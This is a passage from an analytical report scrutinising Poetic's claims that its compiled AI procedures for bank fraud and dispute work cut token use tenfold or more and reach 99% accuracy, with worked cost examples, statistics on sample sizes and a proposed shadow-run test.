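Wagner goes too far when she says that, with the impact entirely known, "there is little risk". The replay shows what the new rule would have done with last year's claims, but people made those claims under last year's rule. Once customers learn that the bank pays every claim under $25, some will dispute purchases they made, and thieves will keep their charges below that limit. Honest customers who never reported a $10 error may start to do so. In the example, about 2,300 extra false claims, an increase of less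 than a quarter in the number of small disputes, would wipe out the $35,000 saving. If Poetic's program already investigates each claim for a few cents, the new rule saves hardly anything to offset the extra refunds.

The records also don't show what would have happened if the bank had decided differently. Suppose it kept an account locked after a fraud alert and the customer never called back. She may have been a thief, or she may have given up and moved to another bank. A replay can show how many such accounts a looser rule would have unlocked, but not how many of them a thief would have emptied.

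Shadow runs have the same weakness. They use new cases, but customers and thieves are still responding to the rule in force. To learn how people react to the new rule, the bank has to apply it to some of them, for example to a random tenth of cardholders for six months, with a cap on losses. Even then, thieves may take longer than six months to notice the change.

### How these programs fail

A wrong rule in the program affects every case that meets its condition, and there is no colleague deciding cases differently who might notice. Poetic says that workflows it supports at Chime have handled 500,000 disputes. If one wrong rule had affected one in a hundred of them, 5,000 cardholders would have received the same wrong answer. But such an error is much easier to fix once someone finds it. The bank can search the log for every case the rule decided, correct the rule and reopen those cases.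 To find a clerk's mistakes, it would have to reread the files.

Changes that alter the meaning of data without causing an error are more worrying. Suppose the bank's card system starts to list merchants by their parent company's name. The dispute program searches for the cardholder's earlier purchases from "Main Street Gym" and finds none, because they are now listed under the parent company. It then treats her as never having been there, blocks her card and reports fraud. No repair starts because the code ran as written, though a disputes specialist would probably notice the problem within a morning.

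The bank can catch some of these failures by monitoring overall results. If the program normally treats 30% of disputes as fraud and the share jumps to 50% overnight, something has probably changed in the data. Checks on individual values help less. A program can reject text that isn't a date from a date field, but as Trooskens and colleagues point out, checking the format of a model's answer won't catch a wrong answer in the right format. A slow change, or one that affects only a few merchants, could go unnoticed for months.

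A repair can also pass every old test and fail on new cases. If a screen changes and the program stops, replaying old cases tests the program's decisions but not the step that broke, because those cases contain values it read from the old screen. The case that failed may be the only evidence about the new screen.

Experiments by García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest how risky that is, although they were building new programs, not repairing old ones. When the AI had only one recorded example, its program for alarms solved four of ten new cases and its program for songs solved two. The AI had treated details of the example, such as the alarm's name, as fixed parts of the procedure. These programs still passed well over half of the individual checks on their results, so a partial test could have made them appear to work. With three examples, both programs solved all ten cases. A bank might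 therefore have staff handle the first few cases after a change and give those to the AI as further examples, even if the repair already appears to work.

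## The claim of ten times fewer tokens

Poetic's programs call a language model rarely, if at all, so they almost certainly use fewer tokens than an agent would, as the company says. The size of the reduction is much less clear, because Poetic made three different claims about it when it announced its funding. It promised "10x fewer tokens than agents" in its launch post and described "near-tokenless execution" in its press release. Wagner claimed "100x less token usage" in an essay published the same day.

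Poetic has not published a baseline for any of these. It hasn't named the agent it compared itself with, the model, or the task, and it hasn't said whether the count includes the tokens used to build the program.

The measured saving can vary several-fold depending on which agent the program is compared with. Each time an agent calls the model, it normally resends its instructions and a record of everything it has done so far. Suppose it starts with 6,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 2,000. The first call sends 6,000 tokens, the twentieth sends 44,000, and all twenty together send 500,000. If an engineer carelessly adds a 200-page manual of 100,000 tokens to the instructions, the total rises to 2.5 million. A program that uses 50,000 tokens per case uses ten times fewer than the first agent and fifty times fewer than the second.

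### A worked month

A simple formula shows when each claim could hold. In one month,

```
the agent uses      N × a
the program uses    C + N × r + K × g
```

All the values below are invented, though the figure for the agent matches the tidy one above.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| N | cases in the month | 10,000 |
| a | tokens the agent uses per case | 500,000 |
| C | tokens to build the program, once | 500 million |
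| r | tokens the program's own model calls use per case | 20,000 |
| K | repairs in the month | 4 |
| g | tokens per repair | 25 million |

The agent uses 5 billion tokens a month. In its first month the program uses 800 million, or 6.25 times fewer: 500 million for building, 200 million for model calls and 100 million for repairs. In later months there is nothing to build, so it uses 300 million a month, about 17 times fewer. The cumulative saving passes tenfold in the third month.

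The number of cases matters a lot, because the bank pays for building and repairs however few cases it has:

| Cases per month | Saving in the first month | Saving in a later month |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none (the program uses more) | 4 times |
| 10,000 | 6 times | 17 times |
| 100,000 | 19 times | 24 times |

The saving in the last column is approaching a limit. The program uses at least N × r tokens, however few go to building and repairs, so the saving can never exceed (N × a) / (N × r), or a/r. In this example, that is 500,000 / 20,000, or 25 times. For a hundredfold saving, r must be at most 1% of a, or 5,000 tokens, and at exactly 5,000 there would be no tokens left for repairs. The four repairs alone use 100 million tokens, so even a program that never called a model would use only 50 times fewer tokens.

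The tenfold and hundredfold claims could describe the same program. If each case needs only 2,000 tokens and the program needs one repair a month, it uses about 9 times fewer tokens in the first month and 111 times fewer in a later month. "Near-tokenless execution" would also fairly describe that program, since the phrase covers only the run stage. This is a charitable reading, and Poetic hasn't offered it.

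Whether r can be that small depends on how much the model has to read. The one-page letter about the gym, with short instructions, would take perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. A broker's scanned claims records might take 40,000, which would limit the saving to a factor of 12.5. So a hundredfold saving is plausible for card disputes but unlikely for the forty warehouses.

The saving also depends on what happens to the cases the program can't handle. If it passes 5% of all cases to an agent, that adds an average of 25,000 tokens per case, and the limit in the original example drops from 25 times to 11. For a hundredfold saving, fewer than one case in a hundred could go to an agent. The bank could send the difficult cases to staff instead, which would keep token use down, but it would have to pay them for the work.

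### What researchers have measured

Nobody outside the company has published a measurement of Poetic's token use, but several groups have measured it in agents that reuse earlier work. The savings range from about twofold to two hundredfold, depending mostly on how much the model still has to do on each run.

*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) reused only the agent's plan. When the agent finished a task, the system removed the names and numbers from its plan and stored the rest under a keyword. When a similar task arrived, a small model adapted the stored plan, so a large model didn't have to write a new one. On average, this halved the cost across tasks that included mathematics problems and questions about financial reports. Accuracy was about 97% of what the large model achieved when it planned every task from scratch. A model still had to carry out the plan each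 time, which limits how far the cost can fall.

In *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the chip company NVIDIA recorded an agent doing a task once, then had AI turn the mechanical steps into programs and leave the judgements to the model. When they ran the same request again, for 87 tasks, average use fell from 1.31 million tokens to 247,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 1.06 million to 273,000 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. That is about five and four times fewer, with about the same quality of results. Where every step became a program, use fell by a factor of eight or nine.

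The NVIDIA study also tested a cheaper alternative, in which AI wrote up the recorded run as a plain text procedure for the agent to follow. This agent used less than twice as many tokens as the compiled version. So Poetic's advantage may be much smaller for a bank that already gives its agent good, short instructions than for one whose agent works things out from scratch.

They also tried compiling from the written instructions alone, without a recorded run. The AI often guessed wrong about details such as what a program's inputs would look like. Building one of these programs and running it once typically took 1.24 times as many tokens as using the agent. Studying past cases and watching staff, as Poetic does, may therefore save tokens as well as prevent errors.

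Token savings above tenfold come from tasks that leave the model very little to do. *FlashScript* (Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2026) turned successful runs into programs for 120 data-analysis tasks and used about 70 times fewer input tokens than an agent with written guidance. In the experiments by García-Carrasco and colleagues with alarms, songs and artists, the agent sent an average of 90,021 input tokens per run and the compiled programs sent 452, about 200 times fewer. Those programs asked a model at most two short questions per run.

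Trooskens and colleagues report using 57 times fewer tokens over 1,000 requests on their short tasks with clean inputs. Writing the program took 9,600 tokens, and having a model handle a request directly took 552, so the program used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests. Because it used no tokens as it ran, r was zero and the saving had no limit. At 10,000 requests it would have been 575 times, so a large multiple can reflect the number of repetitions as much as the method.

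These are all laboratory tests. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) provides the best evidence from daily use. It describes a Microsoft system that deals with tens of thousands of faults a month in the company's cloud network. An agent handles each new kind of fault. After at least ten successful runs, the system can replace some of the agent's reasoning with fixed steps, and after at least fifty more it can remove the model, subject to human review. An agent run uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, a mixed run 1,000 to 5,000, and a fully fixed run none.

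After eight months, 45% of runs were fully fixed, 30% were mixed and 25% still used the agent. If each type of run used the middle of its token range, the average run would use 8,400 tokens instead of 30,000. That is 3.6 times fewer, far short of a hundredfold reduction, and it fits Malik's report that the cost per fault fell by more than 70%. Nearly nine-tenths of the remaining tokens would come from the runs that still used the agent. Malik works on the system and had no controlled comparison, and a bank's disputes may be more repetitive than network faults.

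A tenfold reduction is therefore believable for repetitive, high-volume work. A hundredfold reduction is possible, but the studies that approached or exceeded it used short tasks with little to read.

### Why the bill falls by a different amount

Poetic's press release also promises "a fraction of the cost of traditional AI agents", but a tenfold cut in tokens doesn't necessarily cut the cost tenfold. In one version of García-Carrasco and colleagues' test, the compiled programs sent their few queries to the same large model that the agent used. They used about 350 times fewer input tokens than the agent, but cost only 20 times less.

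Much of the gap comes from caching. When an agent sends the same instructions and history again, the supplier can reuse the work it did on that text the first time, and charges much less for it. In this test, 88% of the agent's input was repeated text, and caching cut its bill by a factor of 11. A program that sends one short question has little to repeat, so its tokens are charged at nearly full price.

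Model prices can also widen the program's cost advantage. When the researchers gave the questions to a small specialised model, the average cost fell to about a 140th of the agent's. But a bank could also run its agent on a cheaper model, which would reduce the saving in dollars but not in tokens.

The other costs are for staff. Suppose the agent's tokens in the example month cost an average of $1 per million after caching, an invented price. The bill is $5,000, or 50 cents a case. At the same price, the program costs $300 in a later month, so the bank saves $4,700. That would not pay for one engineer on site, let alone the experts who review results and approve changes. An agent needs engineers and reviewers too, so the overall saving also depends on how many more or fewer the program needs. Poetic hasn't published those staffing figures or its prices.

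At $8 a case, as in the earlier example of small disputes, staff would cost $80,000 for the same month. An agent that did the work properly would save the bank $75,000 of that, even before any token saving. On these figures, whether the agent can be trusted with the work matters far more than how many tokens it uses. At $10 per million tokens, the agent would cost $50,000, and the token saving would be worth having on its own.

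### Return on Tokens

Wagner wants companies to judge their spending on AI by a measure she calls Return on Tokens, or ROT:

```
ROT = (value of output - cost of tokens) / cost of tokens × 100
```

This is the usual formula for return on investment, with tokens as the only cost. It is clearly better than rewarding people for using more tokens, the practice Wagner was arguing against, but it has problems as a way to choose between systems.

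If each finished case in the worked month is valued at the $8 that a person would have cost, the agent does $80,000 of work with $5,000 of tokens, a ROT of 1,500%. The program does the same work with $300 of tokens, a ROT of about 26,600%. The program's ROT is almost 18 times the agent's, but the bank is only $4,700 better off, a gain of about 6%. If the program needs $20,000 a month more in engineers' time than the agent does, the bank is worse off than with the agent, but the program's ROT doesn't change.

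The formula also favours small projects. Spending $1 on tokens to save $1,000 gives a ROT of 99,900%, while spending $1 million to save $10 million gives only 900%. Most companies would prefer the second project, because it saves $9 million after token costs and the first saves $999. The formula is undefined for tools that use no tokens, such as a spreadsheet, because it would require dividing by zero.

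Valuing the output is harder still, and Wagner concedes that companies start with cost because it is easier to measure. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May 2026 that it was very hard to connect its programmers' heavy use of AI with more useful features for customers, and that the link "is not there yet" (Quartz, 2026).

Poetic has an advantage here, because a bank can count disputes and knows roughly what it pays people to handle them. But the $8 covers only labour, not the harm done by wrong decisions. A bank would have to estimate how often those happen under both the old process and the new one. And if the bank would otherwise use an agent that does the job equally well for 50 cents, the program's value is less than the full $8.

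### The argument over token spending in 2026

Poetic announced itself at a very good time to sell savings on AI. Over the previous year, many companies had urged staff to use as much AI as possible, a practice nicknamed "tokenmaxxing". Some, including Uber, ranked employees by use on internal leaderboards. In April 2026, The Information reported, in *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets*, that Uber had used up its annual AI budget in a few months, largely through Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code. "I'm back to the drawing board," said Praveen Neppalli Naga, Uber's chief technology officer.

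Part of the problem was that Anthropic had moved from a flat fee to charging by use, according to Fortune (2026), so heavier use of an agent now raised the bill. The Information found many other firms struggling with the change. Uber then limited employees' spending on AI coding tools to $1,500 a month (Outlook Business, *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget*).

Wagner's essay came out a few weeks later and drew heavily on all this. She called tokenmaxxing "a mass delusion" and compared agents to AI lab employees who carry their customers' credit cards. OpenAI, one of her investors, earns its money from tokens. She also mentioned that Amazon had shut down its leaderboard and that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had written about sending routine work to cheaper models. Kleiner Perkins likewise cited Uber's doubts when explaining why Poetic's design mattered.

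However, Uber is a poor example for Poetic's purposes, because it used most of its tokens to write software, where each task is different and there is no fixed procedure to compile. The story shows that large companies had begun to worry about token bills, but it has little bearing on how much a bank would save on card disputes.

Uber also went on to control its costs without giving up agents. Its engineer Uday Kiran Medisetty broke the bill into six factors, which Port's *Inside the Software Factory* reproduces:

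```
total spend = users × sessions per user × turns per session
              × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token
```

Uber wanted more users and sessions, so it worked on the other factors. It sent small tasks to cheaper models, capped each interactive session at 400,000 tokens, and kept cached text for an hour instead of five minutes, because engineers often paused for more than five minutes. Uber said that by August, with the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests had fallen by almost 34% from its peak and the cost per session by 52%. The company told Axios that weekly requests from agents had grown 9.4 times since February, while total spending had been stable since April (*Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps*, 2026).

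These are Uber's own figures for programming, but they show that the agents Poetic compares itself with are getting cheaper to run. If a bank used similar measures to halve its agent's tokens per case, a tenfold saving would become fivefold without any change to Poetic's program.

### Prices and spending at the end of 2026

Tokens have become much cheaper, but companies are spending more on them. Rogelberg (2026), in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, cites a Silicon Data index in which the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. The consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 but consumption grew by 450%, which implies that spending rose to about 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons,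 who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal.

Agents explain much of this, since they use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. According to research cited by Fortune, AI suppliers are also unlikely to pass on all of their savings.

Several surveys from the second half of 2026 suggest that executives are still worried about AI costs. In July, most senior leaders surveyed by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. In October, Kelly (2026) reported in *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'* that, according to the software company Cloudera, 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned AI plans for the same reason. Cawley (2026) reported in *Over half of businesses admit they're facing significantly higher AI costs* that over half of businesses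 faced significantly higher AI costs than they had expected. EY and Cloudera both sell products or advice to companies facing these costs, so their figures deserve some caution.

IBM, which also sells such advice, surveyed 1,000 executives at large organisations. They expected to spend 49% more on tokens in 2027, according to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *2027年AI代币支出将增49% 治理缺失或拖累回报* (2026). Of the organisations, 57% either didn't monitor their token use or had set no formal limit on it. IBM also estimated that simpler models, at a tenth of the cost, would be good enough for 80% of uses.

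That last estimate is awkward for a company that sells token savings. If the agent in the worked month could run on a model at a tenth of the price, its bill would fall from $5,000 to $500. Even if the program's few model calls and repairs also cost a tenth as much, replacing the agent with the program would save the bank only $470 a month in tokens.

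## What the accuracy and savings figures show

In the worked month, staff time was worth far more than tokens, but a bank can save staff time only if it trusts the program's decisions. Poetic's case for that trust rests on a few percentages. Poetic (2026) gave some in its June press release, and Poetic's website carried others as it stood on 13 June. These are the main ones, in their exact words:

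| Customer | Published result | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| SoFi | "99%+ quality executing fraud investigations end-to-end in just five weeks" | Press release |
| SoFi | "99%", labelled "Quality for auto-decisioning fraud" | Website |
| SoFi | "100% process adherence, even in our most complex compliance investigations" | Chief executive Anthony Noto, in the press release |
| AIG | "99%+ accuracy on a complex, multi-hour process" | Press release |
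| AIG | "99%+ quality outcomes on multi-hour processes" | Executive chairman Peter Zaffino, on the website |
| Chime | "500,000", labelled "Disputes handled through Poetic-supported workflows" | Website |
| Unnamed | "100%", labelled "Process adherence for KYC at a top bank" | Website |
| Unnamed | "double-digit millions in savings for Fortune 500 companies" | Press release |

Poetic doesn't define any of the percentages or say how many cases they cover. A bank's fraud cases and an insurer's multi-hour process both came out at 99%, which is a little odd. This may be because a program has to reach 99% before a customer puts it into service. Poetic says its system improves with feedback "until it reaches production quality", and Wagner told theCUBE that accuracy is "very measurable before you reach production". If so, the figures come from a test before launch, and the results since then could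 be better or worse.

The five weeks at SoFi are hard to reconcile with Wagner's 3,000 unwritten rules, since learning them all would have meant learning 120 every working day. Even if 3,000 just means "a great many", the first process at SoFi was probably fairly narrow. Poetic also hasn't said when the five weeks began.

### Accuracy, quality and process adherence

Accuracy is the share of cases decided correctly, so measuring it requires knowing the right answer. In a bank's back office, quality usually means the score a reviewer gives after checking a sample of finished cases against a list that might include the decision, the evidence and the notes. A correct decision with poor notes can lose marks. Process adherence is the share of cases in which every required step was followed, whether or not the decision was right.

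Poetic seems to use "accuracy" and "quality" interchangeably. Its press release uses "accuracy" for AIG's result, while Zaffino uses "quality", apparently for the same result.

Suppose a caller who claims to work for a bank's fraud team persuades a customer to move $2,000 to a "safe account". She makes the payment at home on her own phone, and it raises an alert. The bank's procedure is to look for recent changes to her phone number or email address, check the device, search for the receiving account in earlier frauds, and ask her to confirm the payment. The first three checks find nothing, because the thief opened the receiving account last week. She confirms the payment because the caller told her to. The program lets the payment through and logs all four steps.

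Process adherence in this case is 100%, but the money is still lost. A fraud analyst who had heard the "safe account" story before might have stopped the payment without doing the device check, which would have been the right decision but a failure on adherence.

A compiled program should score close to 100% on adherence, since code doesn't skip steps. It would fall short mainly if the translation dropped a step or a screen failed to load. If the list of steps comes from the AI operating procedure, a perfect score shows only that the code matches the text it came from. A perfect score against the bank's own manual would be better evidence that the program follows the bank's procedure.

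This makes the two 100% figures the easiest in the table to believe, but the least informative about whether the decisions were right. They are still useful to a bank, because people do miss steps and anti-money-laundering examiners look for missed steps.

AIG's 99% figure could be the share of individual facts that are right or the share of submissions that are entirely right. Suppose the insurer needs ten facts about each of the broker's forty warehouses, such as the address, building material and value. If 99% of those 400 facts are right, the average submission contains four errors, and fewer than one submission in fifty has none, assuming errors are independent (0.99 to the power of 400 is about 1.8%). If 99% of submissions are entirely right, the program is extremely good. The figure probably doesn't measure whether the underwriting decisions were sound, because that can take years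 to find out.

The Next Web reported "100 per cent accuracy on automated fraud decisioning", but 99% quality is the better figure to use because Poetic itself published it. The article follows the website's phrasing closely in other places, so the reporter may have seen an earlier version of the site that Poetic then corrected. Or the reporter may have confused the 99% for fraud with the neighbouring 100% for KYC. The 100% didn't come from Zaveri's Bloomberg report of the same day, which has no accuracy figure.

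### How a 99% accurate system can miss half the fraud

Most fraud alerts are false alarms. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are real fraud. A program that clears every alert is right 9,800 times, so it is 98% accurate even though it misses all 200 cases of fraud.

A system with 99% accuracy makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and their total cost depends on which kind they are. In the table below, each missed fraud costs the bank $2,000 and each wrongly locked account costs it $50 in staff time and goodwill. Both figures are invented, and the second leaves out the harm a lock can do to a customer whose rent is due.

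| System | Frauds caught, of 200 | Honest customers locked out | Accuracy | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clears everything | 0 | 0 | 98% | $400,000 |
| Cautious about locking | 100 | 0 | 99% | $200,000 |
| In between | 150 | 50 | 99% | $102,500 |
| Quick to lock | 200 | 100 | 99% | $5,000 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy for three of these systems, though one costs forty times as much as another. To tell them apart, a bank needs to know what share of real frauds each system catches and what share of honest customers it locks out. Poetic has published neither figure for SoFi.

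In her essay, Wagner describes asking a company about its fraud agent and hearing that it was about 50% accurate, when "People are at 99%!" If 2% of alerts were fraud, clearing every alert would be 98% accurate, far better than the agent. So either those alerts contained much more fraud, or the company was measuring something else, perhaps whether the agent got every part of an investigation right. The fraud rate and the measure of accuracy are also unclear for the 99% figure at SoFi.

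### How many cases the figures would need

Suppose experts at a customer review 300 of the program's decisions and find no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 1%. If it were exactly 1%, each case would have a 99% chance of being right, and the chance of 300 right in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Statisticians usually treat anything less likely than that as ruled out, so 300 clean cases rule out error rates above roughly 1% and nothing lower. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of cases.)

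If the experts find three mistakes, the sample is 99% accurate, but the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%.

A bank can learn even less about fraud from the sample. At a 2% fraud rate, the 300 cases contain about six frauds. By the same reasoning as before, a program that catches all six could still miss almost 40% of frauds in general.

Poetic hasn't published its sample sizes, but 300 cases is a realistic sample for a five-week project. If an expert needs 20 minutes to check each case properly, that takes 100 hours. A customer could score many more cases by comparing the program's decisions with past staff decisions, but that measures how often the program agrees with staff, even when staff were wrong.

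Repeated testing can also inflate a score. Suppose a program is stuck at 98% accuracy, and its team tests it on 300 new cases every week and declares success the first time it makes three mistakes or fewer. The program has about a 15% chance of passing in any one week, but about a 55% chance of passing at least once in five weeks. The problem is worse if the team reuses cases that experts have already corrected, because the program now has rules written for those cases. Poetic hasn't said whether it sets aside fresh cases for a final test, though it may well do so, since the practice is ordinary in machine learning and would be familiar to Wagner.

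The only published figure for Chime is the number of disputes, 500,000. Poetic gives no error rate for them, and a 1% rate would mean 5,000 mistakes. The phrase "Poetic-supported workflows" could mean that the program decided each dispute, or that it read the letter and collected the transaction records before a specialist decided. The website also doesn't give the period in which the disputes arrived.

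### Whether the program beats the staff

A 1% error rate would help Chime's cardholders if specialists had been getting 3% of disputes wrong, but would hurt them if the specialists' error rate had been 0.5%. Human error rates are therefore the most useful figures Poetic could add.

Poetic's investors say that the program beats people. In the press release, Leigh Marie Braswell of Kleiner Perkins praises "accuracy that exceeds what human teams can deliver". Kleiner Perkins also says that a major insurer got higher accuracy from the program than from its own team on one of its most demanding processes, but gives no numbers for either. The subtitle of the press release includes the phrase "super-human quality" but follows it with a comparison to AI agents, not humans.

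If Wagner is right that people are 99% accurate, a program that is 99% accurate only matches them. A program could be 99.5% accurate, which would halve the mistakes, but to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a researcher would need about 4,700 cases decided by people and another 4,700 decided by the program.

The comparison also has to use the same cases. Noto says Poetic runs "many" of SoFi's fraud processes end to end, and a sensible design would pass difficult cases to staff. The following figures are invented, but show what can go wrong:

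| Cases | Staff error rate | Program error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 easy ones | 0.5% (30 mistakes) | 1% (60 mistakes) |
| 4,000 hard ones | 5% (200 mistakes) | passed to staff |
| All the cases each one decided | 2.3% | 1% |

On the cases that both decided, the program makes twice as many mistakes as the staff. It looks more than twice as good overall only because the staff also handle the hard cases. An accuracy figure for "auto-decisioning" therefore means little without the share of cases the program decided by itself.

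The accuracy figures also depend on who decides what counts as a mistake. The customer's experts know the work better than anyone else available, but their corrections shaped the program, so they may miss the errors it makes. A reviewer who sees the program's answer first will also tend to agree with it, especially after it has been right a few hundred times.

Later events reveal some mistakes that reviewers miss. If the program unlocks an account and a thief empties it, the customer will tell the bank. An honest customer who remains locked out may appeal or just leave. Appeals are therefore an important but incomplete check on wrongful lockouts. Poetic hasn't published how many customers appealed against its programs' decisions, or how many won.

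### How large the savings could be

The Next Web reported savings of $200 million a year on fraud detection at one Fortune 500 financial firm. Insurtech Insights gave the figure as "approximately $200m" the next day, and may have taken it from The Next Web. The press release gives a lower figure, "double-digit millions" ($10 million to $99 million), apparently for several companies together. *OpenAI-backed start-up targets insurance processes* (2026), in Bermuda's Royal Gazette, quotes the lower figure.

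Both savings figures could be true. Savings at a rate of $200 million a year take six months to reach $100 million, so a program that had been running for less than that would have saved double-digit millions so far. The larger figure could also be a forecast for when the program handles all of the firm's alerts, or it could include thefts prevented as well as staff costs. Like the 100% accuracy figure, it may have appeared briefly on Poetic's website. The press release used the smaller figure, which is some reason to doubt the larger one, because a company announcing its funding would normally use its best number.

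A rough estimate of staff costs also supports the smaller figure. A start-up that sells fraud-investigation software says in its profile on the investor Y Combinator's website that an offshore fraud analyst costs $43,000 a year and handles about 250 cases a month, or about $14 a case. To save $200 million at that rate, a firm would have to replace about 4,650 analysts, who would handle 14 million cases a year. Only a very large bank could have that many analysts. The start-up has an incentive to overstate what analysts cost, but American staff would cost more than offshore staff, so the true number might be half that.

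By contrast, Chime's 500,000 disputes would be worth about $7 million at $14 each, if the program did all the work. It would take only a few customers of that size to reach double-digit millions.

Preventing theft could save much more. Stopping 100,000 thefts of $2,000 each would save $200 million. But to claim that sum, the firm would need to know how many of those thefts its staff would have stopped anyway, which is much harder to establish than payroll costs.

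Poetic also hasn't said whether the savings are before or after its own fees. This could make a big difference, because its revenue, at an "eight-figure run rate" in 2025, is in the same $10 million to $99 million range as the savings. If customers saved $40 million before fees and paid Poetic $30 million, both statements would be accurate, and the customers would be $10 million better off before subtracting the cost of their experts' time reviewing cases and the cost of correcting mistakes.

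### What the customers confirm

The best evidence that Poetic's programs do useful work is that Noto and Zaffino, who both run large listed companies, put their names to these results. Neither is likely to have done so if the software had failed. But a supplier chooses which quotations to publish, and neither man gives details an outsider could check.

Zaffino's full statement is more qualified than the figure taken from it. He says that Wagner and her team "have the potential to redefine" how companies manage complex work, and he credits the results to "sophisticated technology and process reengineering". Process reengineering means redesigning the work, for example by removing an unnecessary approval. AIG could have got some of the results that way without new software, and Zaffino doesn't say how much came from the technology and how much from the redesign.

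Noto's most concrete claim is that members no longer wait days to get back into their accounts. This is easy to believe, since a program can open an alert as soon as it arrives, and most of the old delay was probably time in a queue. The wait would be shorter even if the program were no more accurate than the staff.

SoFi's calls with investors give no information about Poetic. In SoFi's *Q1 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026), six weeks before Poetic's announcement, Noto talked about the bank's own risk and fraud platform, whose seven products SoFi also offers to other companies. The platform often uses more than 600 pieces of data for a single decision. He did not mention Poetic, and nobody did on SoFi's next call, on 29 July.

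We can't conclude much from this silence. Executives use these calls to talk about growth, loans and profits, and SoFi had $1.2 billion in revenue that quarter. A saving of a few million dollars on fraud investigations would be too small to mention. SoFi also has little reason to advertise another company's software to banks that it hopes will buy its own.

The seven products make it harder to tell what Poetic contributed, and they aren't the only other software involved. *How SoFi Drives Performance with a Modern Risk Decisioning Platform*, a page from another supplier, Oscilar, lists fraud detection among SoFi's uses of Oscilar's system. If one of these systems got better at raising alerts, so that fewer honest customers were locked out, the bank's fraud figures would improve even if Poetic's program stayed the same. Noto's "improving quality metrics" could therefore reflect several changes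 at once.

Chime cited AI when it laid off 10% of its workers in July, according to *The lessons Chime and Visa's layoffs have for banks* (Adams, 2026) in American Banker. Adams also writes that bots usually aren't directly replacing workers in such cuts. Unless we know which jobs Chime cut, we can't count them as savings from Poetic's dispute work.

In the press release, Wagner also cites a "100% pilot to production conversion rate", meaning that every customer that tried Poetic's software on a small scale went on to use it for real work. This counts in Poetic's favour, because those customers had seen results that outsiders haven't. But the company had four employees in 2025, so it can't have run many pilots. If it ran five, a perfect record would be consistent with a long-run success rate as low as 55%.

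The rate also depends on how failure and production are defined. A pilot that is still dragging on hasn't failed yet, and a program is in production even if it handles only one kind of dispute for one team. Poetic and the customer also choose the process together, so they can avoid the ones most likely to fail. None of this makes the claim false, and Poetic could easily add the number of pilots.

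### A test that would settle the matter

A bank could test how well the program works without putting customers at risk. It would freeze one version and, for the next few months, send every fraud alert to both the program and the staff. The staff would make the real decisions, and neither the staff nor the program would see the other's answers. Because all the alerts would arrive after the freeze, no expert could have already corrected the program's handling of them.

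At a 2% fraud rate, 20,000 alerts would include about 400 frauds, enough to measure the share of fraud caught to within about three percentage points. The bank would then wait another 90 days, because victims don't always notice a theft right away.

Only a small share of the 20,000 cases would need rechecking. If the program and the staff are each right about 99% of the time, they can disagree on at most about 400. Two experienced investigators from outside the project would judge those cases separately, without knowing which answer came from the program, and a third would decide any case on which they disagreed. The two would also judge 600 random cases in which the program and the staff agreed, to look for mistakes that both had made. At 20 minutes a case, the two investigators would need about 670 hours between them, which is little work for a bank that plans to automate the work of hundreds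 of people.

The bank would report how many frauds the program and the staff each caught, and how many honest customers each locked out, on the same cases. If the program left some alerts undecided, the bank would report how many and compare the program with the staff only on the rest. It would report process adherence separately. Ideally the test would run long enough to include at least one repair to the program, since a program that was 99% accurate in March may no longer be after a new screen is introduced in May.

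Shadow running can't measure savings or appeals, because the program's decisions have no effect. To measure those, the bank would need a second stage, assigning alerts at random to the program or to the staff for six months. It would then compare thefts, successful appeals and total costs, including Poetic's fees and the time of everyone who supervises the program. The bank could measure the saving directly as the difference in cost.

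AIG could run a version of the first stage with brokers' submissions, assuming Poetic automates the processing of those submissions there. Two underwriting assistants would enter each submission independently, and a third would resolve any differences. AIG would then compare the program's version with the resolved one, both fact by fact and submission by submission.

Poetic's customers have probably done parts of this already. Wagner's essay recommends shadow runs and tests on past cases, and a large bank would be reckless to automate fraud decisions without them. Customers may also have a good reason to keep the results private, because criminals could target a bank that is known to miss many frauds. But an outside auditor could publish the number of cases and the ratio of the program's mistakes to the staff's without revealing the catch rate.

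## Fixed programs compared with AI agents

A program that beat the staff in such a test could still lose to an AI agent that followed the same procedure. Wagner thinks agents are the wrong design for most business work, for three reasons. They improvise, and approach a repetitive task "like every day is their first day on the job". They lack the unwritten rules, because the engineers who build them work far from the people who know those rules. And companies often deploy them without a measurable goal, so nobody can tell whether the results are good. She expects code to do most work inside companies, apart from chat, within five years.

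The complaints about missing rules and goals concern how companies use agents. A bank could give an agent the AI operating procedure that Poetic's engineers spent weeks preparing, and score it on the same past cases as the program. Better instructions can help a lot. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) rewrote business procedures to name the exact tool for each step, the thresholds and the exceptions. The model DeepSeek V3.2 then resolved 83% of cases, up from 61%. But in Xu and colleagues' test, agents given clearer rewritten procedures still did worse than the compiled workflows. It isn't settled how much of the gap good instructions can close.

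### The case for agents

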